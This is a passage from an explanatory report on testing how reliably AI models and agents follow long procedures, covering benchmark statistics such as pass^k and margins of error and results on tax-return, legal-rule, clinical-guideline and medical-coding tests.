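Panda and colleagues also checked individual steps for the ten models that usually showed their work. On average, these models completed 89% of a 5-step procedure before their first error, but only 28% of a 95-step one. The first error was most often an arithmetic slip. Losing track of the procedure, for example by skipping a step or using the wrong earlier value, accounted for 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures and 36.3% in the longest. Seven of the ten models gave the right answer despite a wrong step in 12% to 20% of examples.

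Some of the failures reflect the test's design more than the models' ability to follow steps, because repeated multiplication produced results as large as 10¹⁹⁰, which are very hard to calculate exactly by hand. When no value in the calculation reached 100, accuracy still fell from 60% for the shortest procedures (5 to 15 steps) to 34% for the longest (85 to 95), but this drop was smaller than the one in the headline figures.

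The prompt was also contradictory, since it called for both the intermediate steps and an output containing only the tagged answer. Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 2% overall. In one published output it answered 42, the number the prompt used to illustrate the format, when the correct result was 8. In 83 outputs that showed intermediate values, all from one group of problems, it got every step right 70% of the time but never got the first tagged answer right.

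### When the model can run code

The study did not cover commercial frontier models, and Panda and colleagues do not claim that its results carry over to tool use. The results probably do not carry over for this arithmetic, because a short program produced the answer key, and an agent that can write and run Python could do the same sums without losing track of the steps.

Tax returns are closer to a real procedure. In Han and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6's score rose from 38% of returns to 95% when it first translated the forms into a program. The program may not explain the whole gain, because web search alone raised the score to 66%. The 38% and 95% scores also seem to come from different numbers of returns, since 38.0% is possible with 50 returns but not with 40, and 95.0% is possible with 40 but not with 50.

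Writing a program does not help every model. In Jurayj and colleagues' experiment, o3 went from 56 correct cases to 75 when it wrote programs in Prolog, a language for logical rules. GPT-5 fell from 76 to 53, because 34 of its programs produced no usable answer and counted as refusals. But its wrong answers fell from 24 to 13, and its average cost per case fell from $299 to $123. Writing programs therefore made GPT-5's outcome accuracy worse but reduced the harm from its errors.

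An agent that can run code still has to work out which rules apply, ask for missing facts and enter the results in the right places. If this takes 60 tool calls, the agent is again carrying out a long procedure, and one wrong call can spoil the rest. The arithmetic results are therefore a reason to test agents on long cases, but they cannot predict how the agents will score.

### Running the same case more than once

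Language models can give different answers to the same case, so testers often run each case several times. Two common scores are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test with simulated airline and retail customers, introduced pass^k because a customer-service agent has to be right every time.

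Two models can each succeed in 80% of single runs in different ways. One might have an 80% chance of success on every case, while the other always solves the same 80% of cases and always fails the rest.

| Model | Single run | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every case | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always solves the same 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The 33% is 0.8⁵. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^k by the single-run score. That ratio is 0.41 for the first model and 1 for the second.

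Pass@k makes sense when someone can recognize a correct result, as a programmer can by running tests on the code. A taxpayer given five different versions of the same return has no such check. Pass^k is more relevant to an office that handles the same kind of case every day. A high value does not mean the failures are harmless, since the consistent model in the table would get the same people's cases wrong every time.

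To estimate these scores, a tester runs each case n times and counts the successes, c. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates are

pass^k = average over cases of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over cases of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

For a case with 6 successes in 8 runs, the estimate of pass^5 is C(6, 5)/C(8, 5) = 6/56, or 11%. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power would give 24%, and on average this method overstates reliability.

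In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs on τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have solved some tasks reliably and others only occasionally. These scores measure only outcomes, so a tester who cares about the procedure should count a run as a success only if the agent met every active obligation.

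### How much a small test can show

The usual 95% margin of error for a score p on N independent cases is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N).

DAPLab's best reported exact-match score is 64.0%, on 55 cases. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36/55) ≈ 0.127, or about 13 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 354 cases.

Rerunning the existing cases takes much less work than writing new ones, but it is not a substitute for new cases. Since 64.0% of 55 is not a whole number, DAPLab's figure is probably an average over several runs. If there were five runs, treating the 275 results as separate cases would give a margin of error of about 6 points, which would be too small. A model that misinterprets the rule in one case will probably fail that case all five times, so the extra runs add little information about how it would do on other cases.

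Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition could narrow the margin by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. If repetition helped as much on DAPLab's cases as it did for the median model in that study, five runs would reduce the 13-point margin to about 11. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning test with 37 questions, had a similar result. The limited number of questions contributed a standard error of 0.15 to a model's average score, compared with 0.08 from run-to-run variation.

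Agents that talk to a simulated client over many steps may vary more than models answering programming questions, so repeating each case could be more useful when testing them. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per case to find out, and then spending the rest of the budget on new cases.

The formula also assumes that the cases are a random sample of those the model will face. Testers checking a regulation should deliberately include every exception, but their score then applies to that mix of cases and not to an ordinary year's filings.

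Small tests also rank models poorly. In Zhou and colleagues' ranking, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs were too close to separate. Testing two models on the same cases helps, because the tester can look only at the cases where they differ. Suppose two models differ on 12 of 55 cases, with one succeeding on eight of those and the other on four. The first leads by four cases, or about 7 points. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 39% of the time.

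## What tests on income tax show

Testers have studied models' work on income tax in unusual detail. Each numbered line of a tax return has written instructions, so testers can check every step against an answer key. In mid-2025, the best model in an early test got fewer than a third of simple returns fully right. By October 2026, a model could translate the tax forms into a program that got every test return right. However, agents that had to gather the facts themselves still made errors on many returns.

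### Early results from 2025

Tax analysts at Column Tax, a company that makes tax-calculation software, wrote the 51 returns in *TaxCalcBench* by hand to test that software. They are fairly simple federal returns for tax year 2024. The invented taxpayers are single, married filing jointly, or heads of household. Their income comes from sources such as wages, self-employment, interest and dividends, and some claim credits for children or childcare.

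Each case supplied every fact as structured data, such as a wage statement with labelled boxes, so the model did not have to collect documents or ask questions. The prompt also listed the lines of Form 1040, the main tax form, with short instructions. The model filled in the form line by line, and a program compared the most important lines with the expected return. The strict score required all of those lines to match, while the lenient score allowed each to be off by up to $5.

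Four models each attempted every return four times at each of five reasoning settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 32% of returns correct on the strict score and 52% on the lenient one, although about 81% of its lines were correct. Claude Opus 4's strict score rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 27% at its best setting, but Gemini 2.5 Pro got its highest strict score at the lowest setting.

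These models are now well out of date, but their errors are still good examples of how a model can depart from a procedure. In one case, a head of household had taxable income of $26,000. Claude Opus 4 added 10% of the first $16,550 to 12% of the remaining $9,450 and got $2,789. Its arithmetic was correct, but the instructions require anyone with taxable income below $100,000 to use a printed table, which gives $2,792. The table has one figure for each $50 band of income, and this figure matches the tax on the middle of the band, $26,025.

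Gemini 2.5 Flash made more serious mistakes on Form 8962, which calculates a credit toward health insurance premiums. It swapped the first two lines of the form, invented a third, and used a poverty line of $15,060 instead of $14,580. The errors then carried over to the main form.

Claude Sonnet 4 subtracted a $1,212 penalty for withdrawing savings early from $1,222 of interest and reported taxable interest of $10. The full $1,222 belongs on that line, and the penalty goes on a separate schedule as an adjustment to income. Adjusted gross income is the same either way if the model does not subtract the penalty twice, so a check of the final tax alone may miss the error.

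*TaxCalcBench* concludes that conventional tax software is still necessary. Column Tax, the company behind the benchmark, sells such software. Later results partly support the conclusion, but they also show that models can now write the software.

### Translating the forms into a program

In October 2026, Han and colleagues used returns from the same benchmark to test formalization, which means translating written rules into a program that a computer can run on a case. Their system works in five steps:

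1. A script finds every cell on a tax form and its label.
2. The system creates an empty function for each cell that needs a calculation.
3. A language model reads the form and its official instructions, then writes the functions in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.
4. The system runs the program on practice returns from OpenTaxSolver, the free tax package, and compares every cell with the expected value.
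5. If a cell is wrong, a model rewrites its function and the system runs the program again, for up to 20 rounds.

Comparing every cell shows where an error began, which matters because some cells depend on chains of up to 30 calculations. Han and colleagues therefore prompt the model to fix the first incorrect cell and leave the rest of the program alone. They compared this with self-debugging, in which the model receives the results of a run and revises the whole program. They then tested the finished programs on separate returns from *TaxCalcBench*.

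These are the shares of tax year 2025 returns with every cell right. A dash means that there is no score for that combination.

| Model | No program | No program, with web search | First draft of program | After self-debugging | After cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
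| Kimi K3 | 6% | – | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium reasoning) | – | – | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

Web search raised GPT-6's score by 28 points, so some of its difficulty probably came from missing information, such as the amounts for that year, rather than faulty arithmetic. Both kinds of repair fixed the remaining errors in its first draft of the program.

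The simpler method, self-debugging, beat cell-by-cell repair by 10 to 20 points for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, but did far worse for GPT-5.5. Han and colleagues suggest that Claude models may be especially good at debugging whole programs because of their training. Their results on the forms for tax year 2024 do not fit this explanation well. Self-debugging lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score from 92% to 76% and GPT-6's from 100% to 86%, while GPT-5.5 scored 73% with self-debugging and 35% with cell-by-cell repair. An office that used either method would need to keep the earlier drafts and check each new one on returns not used in the repair.

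GPT-5.5 scored 35% on the 2024 forms mainly because one function in its program miscalculated the refund line. This made every return with a refund wrong, even though the program got 91% of all cells right.

### How far to trust the 100%

The mismatch in the number of returns affects the whole table for 2025, not only GPT-6's scores. All the scores without a program fit 50 returns, and all the scores with a program fit 40. The 2024 scores fit 51, the size Han and colleagues give for the test set. They do not explain the difference.

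If the 40 returns are a subset of the 50, the ten missing ones can't change which method scored higher, however hard they were. GPT-6's first draft got 38 of the 40 right, so it would score at least 38/50 = 76% on the full set, above the 66% it achieved with web search. Claude Opus 5.5's first draft got 21 of the 40 right, so it would score between 42% and 62%, below its 64% with web search. After self-debugging, it got 38 right, or at least 76% of the 50. Writing a program therefore helped this model only after it debugged the program.

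The repair prompt also included a hint that the reference programs often round to whole dollars only when the input comes from *TaxCalcBench*, and a warning against rounding elsewhere. The prompt contained no test returns or answers, but the hint could still have raised the strict score, because one wrongly rounded cell fails a return. It cannot explain most of GPT-6's success, because the model's first draft scored 95% before any repair.

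A perfect score also covers only the parts of the program that the returns use. The practice returns for 2025 used 93% of the cells but only 44% of the branches (the alternative paths a calculation can take). The test returns used about 73% of the branches, so more than a quarter had no effect on the 100% score, including any exceptions that none of the test taxpayers qualified for.

Han and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 cells more thoroughly, using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to compare Claude Opus 5.5's functions with the reference versions. For 43 cells, the agent proved that the two functions always give the same result. For each of the other seven, it found an input on which they differ. Six of these differences were due to errors by Claude Opus 5.5. The seventh was due to an error in the reference program, which gave certain widowed taxpayers a $400,000 amount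 when the instructions specify $200,000.

One of the six errors was in the Virginia state form. The program looked for the spouse's date of birth under a label without a colon, but the label in the input file had one, so the program never counted a spouse over 65. A test return would reveal this mistake only if the spouse was over 65, though a proof that covers every possible input would also reveal it.

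### An agent that has to ask questions

Filling in a return from complete data leaves out much of a tax preparer's job. In TaxLab, DAPLab gives an agent only some of the facts. The agent can get the rest by asking a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the specific question asked.

TaxLab's answer key comes from a program of 3,142 rules covering 63 issues in federal individual income tax. Each rule determines one field and specifies which facts and earlier fields it uses, when it applies, what it does to the field, and which official source supports it. A certified public accountant checked every rule against its source. Running the rules on a taxpayer's facts produces a completed return and a record of the rules that produced each figure.

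A CPA designed ten initial cases, and a language model generated taxpayer facts that would trigger a wide range of rules. The final test has 55 cases for tax year 2025, which together cover all 63 issues. A CPA reviewed every case. DAPLab knew which rules each case used, so it could measure how much the cases overlap. A typical pair shares only about a fifth of its combined issues or rules.

The agent starts with an empty tax workbook, a fixed collection of IRS guidance, and tools for reading and editing the workbook. It has 30 minutes. DAPLab reports three scores:

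| Score | What has to be right | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final return accuracy | The final outcome on Form 1040 | 81.8% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Compliance field accuracy | Each field that a CPA marked as important, counted separately | 91.9% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Perfect filing accuracy | Every one of those important fields on a return | 64.0% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the best final-return score, reaching the right outcome on 81.8% of returns. A different model had the best all-fields score, getting all the important fields right on 64.0% of returns, so Claude Fable 5.1 did so on at most 64.0%. It therefore reached the right outcome with at least one of those fields wrong on at least 81.8 − 64.0 = 17.8% of all returns, which is at least a fifth of the returns whose outcome it got right.

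An office that chose a model by the final outcome would pick Claude Fable 5.1, and one that wanted complete returns might pick Claude Opus 5.5. The size of Claude Opus 5.5's advantage on complete returns is uncertain, given the margin of about 13 points on 55 cases. Some of the wrong fields might have no further effect, while others could matter in an audit or feed into the next year's return.

GPT-6 Astra's all-fields score was 7.3 points higher with access to the IRS documents. This is a difference of about four returns out of 55, which is small enough to be due to chance.

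None of the three scores takes the agent's questions into account. An agent that guesses a missing fact correctly gets full credit, and one that asks the right question but misapplies the answer gets the same mark for that field as one that never asked. Measuring the interview itself would also require a list of the facts the agent must obtain in each case.

### Where the mistakes begin

A tester can also group the checks by how far into the return they come. micro1's *Realm*, a set of tests by a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made data, does this for federal returns. The agent receives a taxpayer's documents and has to decide which forms to file and then complete them. Tax professionals wrote at least 20 checks for each case. On April 10, 2026, the company tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with these approximate results:

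| Stage | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Copying a value from a document to the correct line | 50% |
| Intermediate calculations, such as adjusted gross income | 40% |
| Final values, such as the tax, credits and refund | 23% |

micro1 interprets the decline as evidence that the models understand the documents and tax concepts well enough, but cannot carry calculations through a long return. The figures do not support the first half of that claim. The models failed half of the checks that required no calculation at all. These checks do require the right form and line, so some of the failures may be forms that the model left out and not numbers that it misread. But either kind of mistake would make the later figures wrong even if the model's arithmetic were perfect.

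The company also has a commercial interest in showing that models need more expert data. It has since added results for newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but the staged figures cover only the three models from April.

Different tasks seem to be hard in corporate tax research. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* has 193 questions that a company's tax department might need to answer. Agents can search the web, look up legal texts and use a calculator. In results from September 2026, numerical questions were the easiest category for nearly every model, with a top score of 88%. The top score was 73% for questions about forms and filings and 71% for those about disputes and precedents. This work differs from filling in a personal return, but the results suggest that calculation is not the main obstacle for newer agents with suitable tools.

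On the same test, a model can earn a high average score through partial credit while missing checks on many questions. Experts wrote about 24 checks per question on average and marked roughly 40% of them as essential; missing an essential check reduces the score for that question to zero. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score of 18 models on this measure, 77.6%, but it passed every check on only 49.2% of the questions. On a public question about New York and California business taxes, eleven models scored zero because they missed the same point about how New York treats a partner with credits from several businesses. Vals AI grades only the final answer and its citations, so the score does not measure how carefully an agent did the research.

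### Writing a new program for each case

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with programs on a wider range of rules. Its 6,232 tasks cover state housing law (5,314), federal tax (376), airline baggage fees (300) and immigration appeals (242). The tax tasks come from SARA, the older tax-law test, and the baggage tasks come from RuleArena, an earlier benchmark. The immigration cases are new, and come from published decisions with the agency's analysis removed.

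The model receives the relevant rules and the facts of one case. It either answers directly or writes a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, and a computer runs the program. In a third version, the prompt includes example programs. Dou and colleagues have the model write a new program for each case, while Han and colleagues reuse one program for every return.

They report scores on small sets of hard cases. These are some of the results for calculating tax (35 cases) and baggage fees (80 cases):

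| Model | Tax, direct | Tax, program | Tax, program with examples | Baggage, direct | Baggage, program | Baggage, program with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.5% | 44.4% | 15.2% | 37.8% | 18.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 44.0% | 33.1% | 28.4% | 40.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 29.5% | 45.8% | 26.6% | 47.0% | 25.6% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2% | 21.9% | 21.6% | 6.2% | 5.7% | 85.8% |

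Writing a program helped three of these models with tax but hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5. Examples greatly improved the baggage programs but made most of the tax programs worse. This may be partly because the airline's policy is the same in every case, so an example program may already contain most of the rules that the next case needs. It can't be the full explanation, because the tax statutes are also the same in every case. The margins of error on the tax scores are mostly 10 to 17 points either way, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

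The way the researchers chose the hard cases also puts program-writing at a disadvantage against direct answers. They had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write two programs each for every task, and marked a task as potentially hard if any of the six failed. People then removed the ambiguous cases. The hard sets therefore contain only tasks on which at least one program had failed, so a score of 44% is weak evidence of how these models would do on ordinary cases.

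After several rounds of training on the benchmark's programs, Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, went from 16% to 60% on the hard baggage cases when it had example programs, but it never reached 10% on the tax calculations.

Dou and colleagues also sorted the errors in cases where GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. When these models wrote tax programs without examples, 52% of the errors came from wrong facts (such as filing status or dependents), 35% from applying the wrong rule, and 13% from calculations or thresholds. In housing law, more than 90% of the errors came from the wrong rule. Few errors were arithmetical, probably because the computer did the arithmetic and the models mostly had to read the law and the case.

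### Whether writing a program counts as following the procedure

A correct program is a good way to follow the procedure for the calculations on a tax return, because it applies the same rules each time and keeps the intermediate values. If each function corresponds to one line of the form, a tax expert can compare it with the instructions for that line. A model that works out the return without a program may skip a line on one return but not on the next, and its written explanation may not show the omission.

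The benefit is larger when an office can reuse the program, because experts can then review it once, as they would any other tax software. If a model writes a new program for every case, it might misread the law differently each time, and someone would have to check each program. The IRS's filing system, Direct File, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build, according to an audit that Han and colleagues cite, so there is a strong reason to let models write the first version.

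A model can get consistent results from a wrong reading of the rules. In micro1's test, Claude Opus 4.6 typically wrote one Python script for the whole return. Its results were highly consistent between runs, but it did not go back to correct its errors. GPT-5.4 worked in smaller steps and checked its calculations. Its results varied more, but its average score was the highest of the three models.

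A model may also write a program from memory instead of from the rules it was supposed to translate. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, had Gemini 3.8 Flash write programs for US income tax and ran them on 2,000 invented returns for tax years 2013 to 2022. The answer key came from TAXSIM, an established tax calculator that economists use. The programs were within $1 of the key on 97.3% of returns when the model had the statute and that year's official amounts, and on 97.0% when it had no legal text.

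The programs did worse, scoring 95.0%, when the model had a version of the statute but not the yearly amounts. Nearly all of the difference came from 84 taxpayers who owed the alternative minimum tax, a separate calculation that applies mainly to some people with high incomes. The supplied statute lacked the section that imposes this tax. On those 84 returns, the programs matched the key 46% of the time, compared with 97% when the model had no legal text. With the yearly amounts included, they matched it every time, even though the section was still missing. Bae suggests that the amounts led the model to use a calculation it had already learned.

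Bae also found that applying the previous year's rules changed the tax by 1% or more on half of the returns. In Han and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5.5's first drafts were right for 92% of the 2024 returns but only 52.5% of the 2025 returns. Outdated memory may have contributed to this drop, but so may a new schedule in the 2025 forms. Altering the supplied instructions, as in the hypothetical version of the FAR, would help a tester find out whether memory played a part.

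The answer key can also be wrong when the program is right. In Bae's test, 52 returns involved a deduction that shrinks as income rises. The statute reduces it in steps, one for each $2,500 of income, but TAXSIM, which supplied the answer key, reduces it smoothly. For 2013 to 2017, all of the remaining errors by programs with the full set of legal texts were differences of $2 to $52 from TAXSIM on these returns, because the programs followed the statute more closely. Dou and colleagues generally kept a reference program if it ran and gave the expected answer, but a faulty program can pass that check. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* found one that produced incorrect amounts of tax as well as the correct one.

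Some provisions have more than one reasonable reading, and a program has to adopt one of them. Bae's main study concerns Korean rules on which firms count as small or medium-sized. One sentence from 2014 can be read as either delaying a three-year grace period for certain firms or denying it to them. The two readings lead to different answers for 189 of the study's yearly company reports. In 130 of these, the firm's own statement of its status matched the stricter reading. This is evidence of how firms applied the rule, but it does not settle what the law means. A tester who graded programs only against one expert's reading would have missed the ambiguity.

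Reading the law and applying it are different skills, and a tester can measure them separately. *RuleTrek* (2026), which tests agents that work with rule documents and case files, has one task for finding the relevant rules, another for applying rules that the tester supplies, and a third that combines the two. For a tax program, the first test could run the program on complete and correct inputs that cover every branch, the second could have the model extract those inputs from a taxpayer's documents, and the third could run the whole process. If the program passes the first test but the model fails the second, rewriting the program's functions will not fix the extraction errors.

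Repairing a program cell by cell also requires practice returns with every cell filled in. Han and colleagues could get these from OpenTaxSolver, but many other regulations have no such software, so experts would have to write the worked examples.

The program does not cover obligations other than calculations. In the IRS's example of the nephew, a program could calculate the credit perfectly, but the preparer, or an agent doing the preparer's job, would still have to establish whether the nephew qualifies and enter that as an input.

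## What tests on clinical protocols, medical coding and sentencing show

A tax form lists its calculations line by line, but doctors, hospital coders and sentencing lawyers first have to find the relevant facts in a long record and work out which part of a guideline or manual applies. Published scores on these tasks are much lower than the best scores on tax returns. Many of the models tested were older or smaller, and the answer keys are less certain because experts often disagree about such cases.

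### Scoring the path through a clinical guideline

In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow a clinical guideline's steps to reach a recommendation. They had GPT-5.2 turn 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into trees of yes-or-no questions that end in recommendations. Each path through a tree became a case, and GPT-5.2 wrote a description of an invented patient to fit it. The benchmark, MEGA-CDP, has a test set of 7,458 cases from 440 guidelines, with a median of six questions per path.

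The researchers ran 16 models on two versions of each case. In the first, the model received the guideline and a full description of the patient, then wrote out its steps and its decision. In the second, it had to interview a simulated patient one question at a time, and its questions counted as its steps.

Both the steps and the final decision received a score. GPT-5.4 Mini rated how closely each of the model's steps matched each reference step. An algorithm then lined up the two sequences without changing their order and calculated the average mismatch. This "path cost" is 0% for a perfect match, so lower is better. These are some of the results:

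| Model | Full description: right decision | Full description: path cost | Interview: right decision | Interview: path cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 32.4% | 45.4% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 75.8% | 41.2% | 26.6% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 65.1% | 44.6% | 28.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 28.4% | 23.7% | 67.4% |

With a full description, GPT-5.4 followed the reference paths most closely of the 16 models. But Qwen3-235B-A22B had the highest share of correct decisions, about 13 percentage points above GPT-5.4's.

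When models had to ask for the facts, their share of correct decisions fell by an average of 40.5 percentage points. Some of this drop came from the test's format. For example, GPT-5.4 completed the dialogue as instructed in only 75% of cases. But even in the dialogues it completed, it was correct at most 32% of the time.

The same model does much better on short administrative procedures. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which checks health agents' tool calls, GPT-5.4 passed 98% of the workflow checks. One workflow requires the agent to set a pharmacy before it resubmits a prescription refill.

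The path cost can penalize a model for departing from an order that the guideline does not require. Chen and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to split any recommendation with several criteria into consecutive questions. If a guideline requires both a symptom and a blood result, one of them has to come first in the tree, and a model that checks the other first is out of sequence.

Suppose the reference path is A, B, C, and each step matches only itself. A model that leaves out B has a path cost of 1/3 (33%). A model that performs all three steps but does B before A has a path cost of at least 50%, so it scores worse than the model that skipped a step, even if the order of A and B does not matter.

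Two people judged which path in each of 200 pairs of model paths was closer to the reference. The path cost matched their choices 90% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. This supports using path cost to measure closeness to the reference path, but it does not show that the guideline required that path.

*CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 121 real patients with lung cancer. Thirteen physicians, nearly all board-certified oncologists, traced the patients' paths through the guideline of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a US alliance of cancer centers. The records averaged about 55,000 characters and took about 46 minutes each to trace. The models then had to find the same paths.

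This study also scored both steps and recommendations, but its step score ignores order. The score is the number of steps in both paths divided by the number in either. If two five-step paths share three steps, the score is 3/7, or 43%. At its medium reasoning setting, GPT-5 averaged 48% on this score, and its final treatment matched the physicians' for 36% of patients. At its high setting, the treatment matched for 34%.

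The physicians also disagreed with one another. On 11 records that two of them traced separately, they chose the same treatment 64% of the time, and their paths overlapped by 69%. Eleven records are too few for a precise estimate, but the disagreement suggests that even an excellent model would fall well short of 100% on this test.

### Choosing the right part of the guideline

In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,586 decisions from NCCN guidelines for 69 types of cancer. A program with fixed rules compared each answer with the answer key. They tested only single decisions, so their results do not show whether a model would complete a whole pathway.

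Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, getting 37.2% of the guideline decisions fully right. GPT-5.5 got 30.2% fully right and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 15.8%. On 36% of the decisions, no model was fully right.

Models had the most trouble when a change in the patient's condition meant switching to a different part of the guideline. For example, if someone with breast cancer develops tumors in the brain, the doctor has to switch from the section on drug treatment to the one on brain metastases. The best model got 14% of these decisions right. Seven of the nine models scored above 40% on decisions that involved several permitted options at the same point in a pathway.

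About 84% of the guideline decisions required asking for more information before acting, and the more decisive models were more likely to skip that step. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were the most willing to act, and they committed to a treatment unsafely or too early on about 21% of the decisions, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models.

The scoring program relies partly on word overlap between a model's answer and the answer key, so it could mark a correct answer wrong if its wording differs from the key's. Two oncologists agreed with 93% of the program's verdicts in a sample, but they saw each verdict before giving their own, which may have influenced them. In a more convincing check, two other oncologists reviewed the answer key for 80 questions that no model got right, without seeing any model's answer, and both thought the key was wrong on only two.

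### Reading the record and applying the rule

When a model chooses the wrong treatment, it may have misread the patient's record or misapplied the guideline. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes using lung cancer cases and small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

In one experiment, a model received structured facts about a patient and the correct stage of the disease, and only had to choose which of nine treatment scenarios applied. A program containing the guideline's rules received the same inputs. The score covered only the choice of scenario, not the steps that led to it.

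| Method | Right scenario |
|---|---|
| Model with the list of scenarios only | 38.3% |
| Model with the guideline's rules for each scenario | 59.5% |
| The same, with instructions to reason step by step | 58.3% |
| Program containing the rules | 79.9% |

The model and the program had the same facts, so the 20-point gap between them comes from applying the rules. The program's score also depended on how the record was read. It was 67% when a model extracted the facts into a structured form, but fell to 25% when the program had only a free-text summary and the model's own estimate of the stage.

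Larger models may need the program less. Lu and colleagues used two much stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to help write the program, but did not test them on the cases.

The program's 79.9% also needs careful interpretation, because the reference scenarios came from a keyword search of clinicians' treatment plans. A mismatch could mean that the program contained an error, that the search misclassified the plan, or that the clinician had a good reason not to follow the guideline.

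### When a clinician rightly departs from the protocol

Clinical guidelines describe what suits most patients. *MedGUIDE* (2025), which turns NCCN decision trees into multiple-choice questions, describes their pathways as broad strategies, not recommendations for a particular patient. Unell and colleagues note that actual treatment may differ from a guideline for reasons including the patient's preferences, drug supply, hospital protocols and the physician's experience.

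For example, suppose a guideline recommends further surgery after doctors have removed an early bowel tumor through an endoscope. The patient has severe heart disease and, after hearing the risks of both options, declines the operation. The doctor monitors the patient instead. A tester could use either the guideline's recommendation or the doctor's decision as the answer key:

| Model's response | Key: surgery | Key: monitoring | What happened |
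|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that the guideline recommends surgery, cites the heart disease and the refusal, and proposes monitoring | Wrong | Right | Reasoned exception |
| Proposes monitoring without considering surgery | Wrong | Right | Missed step |
| Recommends surgery and ignores the refusal | Right | Wrong | Missed facts |

Neither key distinguishes the first response from the second. To tell them apart, the tester has to check whether the model identified the standard recommendation, whether it gave a reason for departing from it, and whether the record supports that reason. Experts should decide in advance which reasons are acceptable. The test also needs a matching case in which the patient is healthy and willing to have the operation.

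An exception to one obligation leaves the others in place. In this example, the doctor still has to explain the risks and record the refusal.

Existing studies cover only parts of this problem. *Guideline adherence in surgical decisions for T1 colorectal cancer after endoscopic resection*, a study of 200 pathology reports, measures how often patients' actual care followed the guideline and, separately, how often recommendations from models and clinicians followed it. This avoids treating actual care as the correct answer, but it does not identify which departures from the guideline had good reasons.

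In *CancerGUIDE*, physicians marked care that did not comply with the guideline and explained why. The benchmark treats "non-compliant" as one more path for a model to predict, so its scores do not distinguish good reasons for non-compliance from bad ones. Even compliance was hard to judge, as the two physicians disagreed about it in 2 of the 11 records they both traced.

The second part of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark contains 419 published case reports on colorectal cancer. The correct answer for each case is the treatment the patient received. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a model that gives the guideline's standard answer will often be marked wrong. In 66% of the cases, no model matched the treatment.

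If a model ranks higher on these cases than on the guideline questions, Zhang and colleagues take that as evidence that it can depart from a guideline for good reasons. GPT-5.5, for example, ranked sixth on the guideline questions and fourth on these cases. A higher ranking is weak evidence of this ability, because a model can name an unusual treatment without noticing that it is unusual or having any reason to prefer it.

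### Two long manuals with exact answers

Diagnosis coding and offense-level calculations seem to avoid the problem of justified deviation, because a manual is supposed to determine one exact answer. In *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026), Soni, Murtaza and colleagues at the insurance company Manulife built a benchmark from both tasks.

In the coding task, the model reads a hospital discharge summary and lists every diagnosis code that applies from ICD-10-CM, the US system for classifying diagnoses. A coder looks up each condition in an alphabetical index, confirms the code in a second list, and applies guidelines on which codes to add, leave out or put first. For one patient in the test, who had constipation caused by opioid painkillers, the ICD-10-CM manual requires one code for the constipation and another for the drug's adverse effect. The complete answer for this patient has 17 codes.

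The 1,000 coding cases come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. Soni and colleagues started with 254,377 admissions and kept those from 2017 to 2019. They then removed any with codes that had changed during that period, so that the rest would fit the 2019 manual. They also dropped admissions without a usable summary and drew the sample from the remaining 38,332. The average case has about 13 codes.

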